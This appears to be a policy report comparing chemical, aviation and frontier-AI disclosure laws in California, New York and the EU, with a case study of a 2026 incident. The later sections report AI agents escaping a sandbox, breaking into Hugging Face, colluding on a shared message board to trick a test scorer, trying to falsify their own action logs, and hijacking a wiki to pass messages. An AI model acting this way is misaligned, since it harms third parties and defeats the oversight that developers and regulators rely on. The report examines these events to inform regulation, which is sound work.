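The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked 1,780 registration files over ten years and found that most failed at least one requirement. This would exaggerate the problem if ECHA chose files that already looked doubtful, but BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, a study for Germany's environment ministry, found much the same. It identified only one file that met every requirement it screened for. It could not reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the files, often because companies had used data from similar substances or argued that they did not need to supply data. A German study completed in 2018 found a higher rate of compliance, but still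 only 31% of high-volume chemicals had compliant registrations, according to Food Packaging Forum (2019).

Two common faults in the German screening were testing a material that did not match the registered substance and failing to follow the proper test guidelines. The duty to file data had given companies a reason to submit something, but not necessarily to make sure the data were good.

The files usually improved once ECHA checked them. Of the 1,442 evaluations it had concluded, 1,235 ended with compliant information. In 2025 it judged 70% of the replies it received to be sufficient. But checking is slow. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency checked registrations for 196 substances that year. At that rate it would need about 110 years to check every substance registered by 2018.

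Some companies skip registration altogether. When inspectors across Europe checked the substances in imported mixtures, they found that one in three of those requiring registration had none, according to CDX's *ECHA REF-12 Results* (2025).

A law that requires data before sale can still take years to produce it. Britain set up its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, and it has achieved even less so far than the EU's. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) report *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* states that most files submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data, because transitional rules gave companies more time to supply it. HSE completed checks on 13 files that year.

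### Pilots who report themselves

An inspector can ask to see a chemical company's studies, but many of the events aviation authorities want to know about leave no such record. If two aircraft pass too close and land safely, the people involved may be the only ones who noticed, and one of them may have broken a rule.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975, and NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send NASA confidential reports of near misses and hazards. NASA removes details that would identify the people who sent them and, with certain exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

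Reporting also brings limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the fine or licence suspension, although it can still find that a violation occurred. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot with a recent violation on file cannot claim it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the gold standard of voluntary reporting and note that it has produced information unavailable from other sources. They attribute its success to the protections for people who report and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. It also helps that NASA does not regulate airlines.

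Aviation kept mandatory reporting alongside voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the government, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body with no regulatory power, investigates accidents. The voluntary system also depends on the FAA's power to punish, because a promise to waive a suspension gives pilots a reason to report only if they might otherwise be suspended.

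America's rail regulator copied the aviation scheme and had NASA run its version too. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it did not work. NASA's independence and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to get most railroads to take part.

### When to compel and when to ask

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power, medicines, dams and cybersecurity. Compulsory reporting mostly covers severe harm that has already happened, such as deaths and serious injuries. These reports can supply much of what a regulator knows. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

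But severe harm is rare, so a regulator that hears only about severe harm learns slowly. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Industries usually collect reports of near misses through voluntary schemes, and safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. This fits the disclosure formula, since an authority has almost no chance of detecting a near miss that nobody reports.

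A voluntary scheme that offers leniency is hard to combine with one meant to hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim find that few systems try to do both, and suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits.

A compulsory scheme needs clear definitions. American car makers once responded to unclear demands for documents about safety defects by giving misleading answers and denying that defects existed. One later recalled cars over faults it had denied were safety problems. Some state laws excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

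These examples are better evidence about how to design a reporting system than about whether to have one, because Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established systems and did not weigh the overall costs against the benefits. Their finding still complicates the information-forcing reply, because a good deal of what regulators learned in these industries came from people who had no legal duty to report it.

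### What carries over to frontier AI

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, compared with the 13,620 that had registered chemicals under REACH by 2018. A British regulator could probably read every file that frontier developers submitted, which would remove the biggest weakness of the European scheme. But confidentiality is harder to maintain with so few companies. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others, but if AISI published an anonymous report about an unusually capable hacking model, people in the industry could often guess who had made it.

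AI also moves much faster than chemicals. Even EPA's quickest test rules took two years, while Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5. Officials who had to make a separate case for testing each model would usually be working on one its developer had already replaced. A standing duty like REACH's avoids this because it applies to new products without a further decision.

The duty would be harder to define for AI. Chemical regulators could ask for an internationally agreed set of basic data, and many of the tests had published guidelines, but they still received a lot of bad files. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. Developers could also carry out the bait-and-switch that worried the Ada Lovelace Institute, much as chemical companies tested materials that did not match what they had registered. Or they could argue that a new model is similar enough to an old one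 to reuse the old results. Chemists can sometimes justify that, but a larger model's new abilities are too hard to predict.

For these reasons, a duty to hand over existing results looks more promising at first than a duty to run a fixed set of tests. It doesn't require agreement on the best test, and in chemicals it would have brought out thousands of unpublished studies. A regulator would still have to check that developers had handed over the bad results too.

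NASA's system is the hardest to copy. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly wants to keep their licence, and the FAA can promise that. A regulator's promise not to fine an AI company would not protect the company from lawsuits, lost customers or rivals. Wei and Heim also doubt that AI developers would cooperate as the aviation industry did, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

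The closest equivalent to the pilot is an engineer inside the company who sees a test go wrong. A confidential channel to AISI might reach such people even if their employer preferred silence. But while pilots risk the FAA suspending their licence, engineers risk losing their jobs, which only employment law can protect, not AISI. AISI, like NASA, has no power to punish, but Britain has no counterpart to the FAA for frontier AI, so neither an engineer nor a company would escape a penalty by confessing.

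## Disclosure and model-access laws in California, New York and the European Union

Like Britain, California chose to study AI before legislating, but its study took about nine months and led to a law that requires developers to disclose information. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models and asked a group of experts for advice. The group reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as taking a "very light-touch approach" based on the group's recommendations.

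New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. The European Union had passed its AI Act in 2024, and in July 2025 it added a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show they are complying.

### What developers must disclose, and to whom

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Largely the same developers | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with heavier duties for the most advanced models |
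| What they publish | A safety framework and a transparency report for each new model | The same two documents | A summary of the training data and, under the code, shortened safety documents where these help to manage risk |
| What goes only to the authority | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Incident reports and other filings | Notice of very advanced models, technical documents, incident reports and, under the code, full safety frameworks and model reports |
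| Power to test models | None in the Act | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 |

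The central part of SB 53, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to explain how it approaches ten subjects, including deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous, using outside evaluators and protecting unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

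California's requirements are process rules in the sense Casper and colleagues use. They do not specify which tests developers must run or what result would be too dangerous, and the legislature could write them without answering most of the questions that troubled Sunak.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had a similar worry to Sunak's. When she signed the RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's.

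New York's original RAISE bill would have let the state's attorney general read safety plans in full, while the public saw redacted versions. Under the final version, developers send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That office can also write rules. Unless it uses them to require more information, New York will learn little in 2027 that developers have not already told California.

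The European rules cover more models and require more of developers. As passed in 2024, the AI Act presumed that a model belonged in its most demanding category if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building such a model. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model. Officials therefore see more than the public does, much as Kolt and colleagues had proposed.

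All three laws identify frontier models by the number of calculations used in training, which is an unreliable measure. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and its accompanying recommendations for California, LawAI, a legal research institute, expects more efficient training to produce models that fall below California's threshold but are more capable than today's best. It proposes making developers report incidents involving any general-purpose model they build. This approach would also work for other disclosure duties.

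### Reading a report and inspecting a model

The American state laws mostly require developers to publish information, but SB 53 lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

This resembles the terms on which METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence, and readers at least know that something is missing. But SB 53 does not create an inspector who can investigate. LawAI considers California's general investigative powers inadequate for this purpose and wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony and examine the AI systems themselves.

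Article 91 of the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

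The Commission can ask for documents without first showing that a model may be dangerous, so it avoids the Catch-22 that hampered American chemical regulators for forty years. It also has a reason to ask for existing files before running new tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for access, allows officials to request source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and every level of access that the company gives its own staff. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot record what they do with the model. Such records could reveal the test questions to the developer and let it prepare for them. AISI can ask for this kind of access but cannot require it.

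The regulation also partly solves a problem American chemical regulators faced in court, where they could not rely on evidence they had kept secret. Before the Commission fines an AI developer, it must give the company the documents behind its preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can usually read fuller versions, provided they do not show them to the company. The Commission can withhold the most sensitive documents in exceptional cases. The European rules apply this arrangement to proceedings over fines, but a British law could use it for challenges to an access order.

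The penalties differ by more than they appear to in the table. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue publishes a false statement about a model, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting it. California's maximum fine of $1 million gives an expected penalty of $200,000, while a European fine of 3% of revenue gives $60 million. Neither authority would necessarily impose the maximum, and the reputational damage from a proven lie about safety would far exceed $1 million. But California's fine is too small to be much of a deterrent by itself.

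The EU has relatively few people to use its powers. Before those powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AISI has more than twice as many technical specialists. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous twelve months. Many of the best evaluators work with the companies, so this requirement may exclude some of them.

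### California's first year

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by the beginning of December 2026. Its most obvious benefit is that it makes some voluntary promises legally binding. If it had applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if the model was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release instead of weeks later. If it had still published late, British parliamentarians could have complained of a breach of law instead of relying on a disputed reading of the Seoul commitments.

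It is less clear how much new information California has gained from its law. A developer can meet its transparency duty by publishing a system card, which leading companies already tended to do when they released a new model, so they would probably have disclosed much of the required information anyway. The law should have more effect on a company that published little before or would like to stop publishing.

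SB 53 may also discourage developers from writing precise frameworks. The law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and a violation can bring a penalty. A developer that promises a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, so promising only "appropriate testing" is much safer. Lawyers will notice this, and frameworks will probably become more generic. A minimum list of required details would help, but whoever wrote it would have to know which details matter, which brings back premise 1 of the study-first argument.

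Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI and found "only partial or vague alignment" with them. This partly supports the worry about generic documents, but the analysis was published on 11 January 2026, ten days after the law took effect, and assesses the statute's requirements rather than companies' later disclosures.

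California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office may therefore be receiving evidence that the British government can get only by asking developers for it.

A serious weakness, according to LawAI, is that the office receives summaries only of the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a developer can limit what California learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. Wagner described the same problem with chemicals. The law also does not authorise the office to share the summaries, so people outside Sacramento may not learn for some time whether they have changed policymakers' views.

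METR saw a fuller version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report than the public did. The difference suggests how much a published document can leave out, though one report from one company cannot show how typical this is. To find out what SB 53 has added, researchers would have to compare companies' documents from before and after January 2026, then check a sample against the unredacted originals. Eleven months of filings provide little material for this, and New York's filings will not begin until 2027.

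### The Commission starts asking

For the AI Act's first year, the Commission could not punish a developer of general-purpose models. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies and received information from them. When its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, it wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes", because it would use compulsion only where dialogue was not sufficient.

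This looks a lot like AISI's relationship with developers, but the threat of a British law was much vaguer. Companies talking to the Commission already had legal duties and knew the date from which it could fine them for breaches.

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Officials also asked how companies protected their models from theft, including theft by other AI systems, and what access they gave to outside evaluators, according to Nemko Digital's summary of a Euractiv report.

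A questionnaire provides less information than a test of a model, but a general power let the Commission question a whole industry at once, including companies with little reason to volunteer information. The Commission has not named the companies or published their answers, so outsiders cannot yet tell how good they were.

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the Commission's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

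This episode comes closer than anything in Britain to a direct test of the information-forcing reply, because the same companies, dealing with the same authority, first chose what to disclose and then had to answer its questions. If their answers contain important facts that were missing from the voluntary disclosures, that would be good evidence that goodwill was not enough. If the answers mostly repeat those disclosures, premise 3 of the study-first argument will be more plausible.

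Nobody outside the Commission and the two companies can say which is true. The AI Office may also want evidence for a legal case, which is a narrower purpose than learning and may require more evidence than would satisfy a curious engineer.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies had answered, but by early December the Commission had not gone beyond written questions over these incidents or used its power to inspect a model.

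### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Commission may also be asking about incidents that the AI Act does not regulate. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption therefore covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

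The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulated network reaches the real world by accident, so its escape fits this definition poorly.

A better argument starts from developers' duties before release. The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to test them adversarially and assess their risks, and it would be strange if the Act did not cover a developer that ran those tests dangerously. Some legal scholars think that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement would begin only at launch. LawAI finds this reading plausible but uncertain. The reading is harder to apply to a model that the developer never means to sell.

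If the exemption is upheld, it could limit what the Commission can learn as well as whom it can fine. Article 91 covers information needed to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act, so a company could argue that the Commission has no right to information about a test that falls outside the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic replied anyway, perhaps because refusing would have looked bad.

California's SB 53, though a much lighter law, expressly covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its developer's controls. The state gets only a summary, but it does not have to argue about whether the model was on the market.

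Both sides of the British argument can cite this case. The European drafters assumed that a model mostly becomes dangerous when someone sells it, which is the kind of mistake Sunak feared from lawmakers who did not understand the technology. Two more years of study might have prevented it. But the drafters could give officials a general power to ask questions without foreseeing escaping agents, and within weeks of gaining that power the officials were using it to ask about containment. The mistake was in the law's scope, and a British bill could avoid it fairly easily by covering a developer's most capable models whether or not they are for sale.

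### Adding independent auditors

In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency reports and, for large developers, annual independent audits. About five of the largest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

An auditor can read confidential files and report only its conclusions, so audits suit information that a company would reasonably keep from competitors. They also make it harder for a developer to select only flattering evidence. But auditors who depend on a handful of large clients may become reluctant to upset them. The drafters evidently worried about this, since the bill would have the GAO report each year on whether the auditors were still independent.

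The bill would give the government no general power to demand documents after an incident. It would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California and New York. If Congress passed it soon, California's SB 53 might lose effect before anyone had worked out what it had achieved.

### Learning from other governments' laws

Defenders of the study-first argument could say that Britain has no need to hurry, since it can watch how these laws perform and copy whatever works. British officials can also read any framework that Anthropic or Google publishes to satisfy California, so a British duty to publish the same thing would add very little.

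Companies' exchanges with the authorities are confidential, including California's internal-use summaries, the Commission's questionnaires and the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. These documents are the most likely to contain something new, so Britain can copy the laws long before it can find out how well they work. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable agreement to protect it. AISI might not qualify, because British ministers insisted in 2023 that it was not a regulator.

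## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the limits of incident-reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a great deal about what had happened, but probably no incident-reporting law then in force required it to report the break-in.

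### How the break-in came to light

The agents were taking a test of how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. They escaped and got into Hugging Face's systems using login details that other people had accidentally exposed online. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

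Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents in a hacking test and decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a piece of shared internal software, and takes it offline |
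| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not yet know which model was behind it, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

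OpenAI's first public account was short. A week later, the company added that its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to match it. In its own 37-page report, OpenAI disclosed some embarrassing facts, such as the decision of 27 June, and conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini points out that the report left out the exact prompt that researchers had given the agents.

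### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI also invited in METR, the non-profit that later assessed Anthropic's research speed, and Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the three investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke in some depth to nine researchers and obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

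In July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Roughly 7% of the records contained small, easily spotted trials of one technique, but the investigators found no large-scale use of it. A government would still want to know about this, because a reliable way to falsify records would undermine the main way anyone monitors these systems, whereas stealing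 answers is ordinary cheating.

Much of this came from the kind of follow-up that Coglianese and colleagues expect from a cooperative source. On their first visit, which lasted two days, the investigators relied on about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. A contested legal demand seems very unlikely to have produced as much within a month.

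But OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded its handling of the incident, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it knew and when. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

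Wijk and colleagues also said that knowing their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back. But legal powers would not have made the records any shorter, and they were far too long to read, so the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack.

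### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes "death or bodily injury"
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion as in the rest of the law
3. loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
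4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring

Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage on anything like that scale, which rules out the first three. This is odd because hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without their developer noticing. That is a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but California counts it only if someone gets hurt.

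For the fourth kind, the deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July analysis for LawAI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), tests the facts of the break-in against each part.

They were unsure whether the deception requirement was met, because nothing public then showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's evidence that agents were testing ways to falsify their records makes this requirement easier to meet. They thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills, not to cause an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation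 OpenAI was running, but the law's exception is worded more narrowly than that.

The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Agents that can hack on their own add to the risk of a catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI, and this attack did limited financial harm. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

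Snow spoke sixteen days before METR published its evidence about these tests. Whether a report was due depended on facts that came out only because OpenAI let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting duty exists to produce such information, so it should not require anyone to have the information first. American chemicals law had the same Catch-22 before 2016.

Even a clear duty to report would have produced little information. OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery, or until about 4 August, to send the state the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Any further report would have been optional. The state would have kept the report confidential, and the public would have waited until 2027 for an anonymised annual summary. OpenAI's blog post of 21 July gave more detail than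 the law would have required.

### New York's deadline and Europe's definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four kinds of incident and requires the same four pieces of information, but gives developers much less time to report. They must do so within 72 hours of concluding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The "reasonable belief" rule should stop a company from gaining time by putting off a conclusion, but the definition of an incident is still narrow. The duty also starts only on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), so it could not have applied in July.

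Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which was already in force, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI argues that the duty depends on what "serious incident" means. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems with particular uses, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and "serious harm to property or the environment".

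Only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and LawAI thinks "property" here means physical objects. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its code but did not physically damage anything, so Article 55, read literally, did not require a report.

The European Commission reads "serious incident" more broadly. Its guidelines include "serious cybersecurity breaches", as does the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, though neither document binds a court. LawAI finds this reading convincing because the duty is meant to keep regulators informed, and a regulator would want to hear about a model that hacks other companies.

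Whether the Act covers testing before release is also disputed. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, takes the narrower view that it does not. LawAI's answer relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale two days before agents broke into Hugging Face. A model can trigger the reporting duty by contributing to an incident indirectly, and the report must then cover the other models involved. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on Sol, so the EU's right to a report may have depended on the Sol agents.

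OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. But LawAI says OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

In another case that spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. The public learned of this from Reuters, which, according to PYMNTS, relied on published research and two people familiar with the episode. The Commission then confirmed that it had a report from OpenAI. It would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed before journalists started asking.

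### What goodwill produced and what it did not guarantee

This incident is fairly good evidence for premise 3 of the study-first argument. Within six weeks of Hugging Face's first notice, the two companies and the outside investigators had published about 150 pages, whereas California's law would have produced a paragraph or two. Those pages answered several questions that Arnold and Llerena had raised in July, including how OpenAI detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings.

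OpenAI was under some pressure to be open, though, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. In the disclosure formula, the chance of detection was high and the penalty for hiding would have been a scandal. By contrast, the events of May and June harmed nobody outside the company, as far as OpenAI's report shows, and the public did not hear of them until August.

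However, OpenAI seems to have disclosed a separate incident without a victim forcing it to. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said on 20 July that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Coglianese and colleagues' model of industry silence predicts roughly this pattern, because a firm gains less by staying quiet once a competitor has disclosed. The companies may also just have checked their own records. Either way, the disclosures followed an attack that the victim happened to catch.

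Nobody can count the incidents that companies did not disclose. In July, KQED asked how often this happened elsewhere and noted that Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had revealed nothing similar. They may have contained their models better, failed to notice an escape, or decided not to mention one. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure cannot tell which, and could easily mistake the companies that disclose most for the most dangerous ones.

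A company that discloses an incident also risks investigation. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, which he could not have done if no one had found out that the company's agents had escaped. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. It may sincerely want better rules, but having already faced the embarrassment of disclosure, it also has a reason to want its competitors to face the same duty to disclose.

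### Repairing the duty

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition that covers incidents like this one. LawAI wants the law to list events that a developer can observe, so nobody has to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. A developer would have to report a model that got around its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, even if nobody was harmed.

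Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its staff saw around 26 May. With California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented anything, since the state has few experts and no power to stop a test. But OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Having to describe the messages to a regulator might have brought them to the leaders' attention sooner.

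A broad definition could also give officials more reports than they can handle. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and many of those attempts bypass some control. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymised reports. For serious events, a company could send a brief notice at once and the details after it had dealt with the problem. This seems workable, although combined reports would lose the detail that made METR's investigation useful.

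LawAI would extend California's reporting duty to near misses and to anything else the developer thinks is important for public safety. A state would struggle to prove what a developer thought, so reporting in the second category would be mostly voluntary in practice. For Europe, LawAI would require reports of near misses that show a material increase in the risk from a model, which would involve the kind of judgement it criticises in SB 53.

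A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. LawAI therefore wants to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from not looking. It also wants to require them to keep the evidence for five years.

Protection for companies that report is harder to design. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the company could still be fined over the incident. LawAI suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, or at least a promise to treat companies as acting in good faith if they report everything. Aviation's waiver does not cover accidents, and one for AI could have a similar exclusion. It would be easy to defend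 shielding OpenAI from penalties over the escapes its staff noticed in May, but shielding it from a lawsuit over the July attack would leave Hugging Face to bear its own losses.

None of these changes alone would have produced the findings about the agents' motives. To get such findings, METR wants independent investigations into the causes of these incidents. The Decoder reports that the investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI granted some of this access in July and August. To compel a company that refused, a law would need to include a power to investigate as well as a duty to report.

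### The questions Britain's minister received

Britain had general rules on reporting personal data breaches but no counterpart to SB 53 or Article 55. On 4 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". She requested an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

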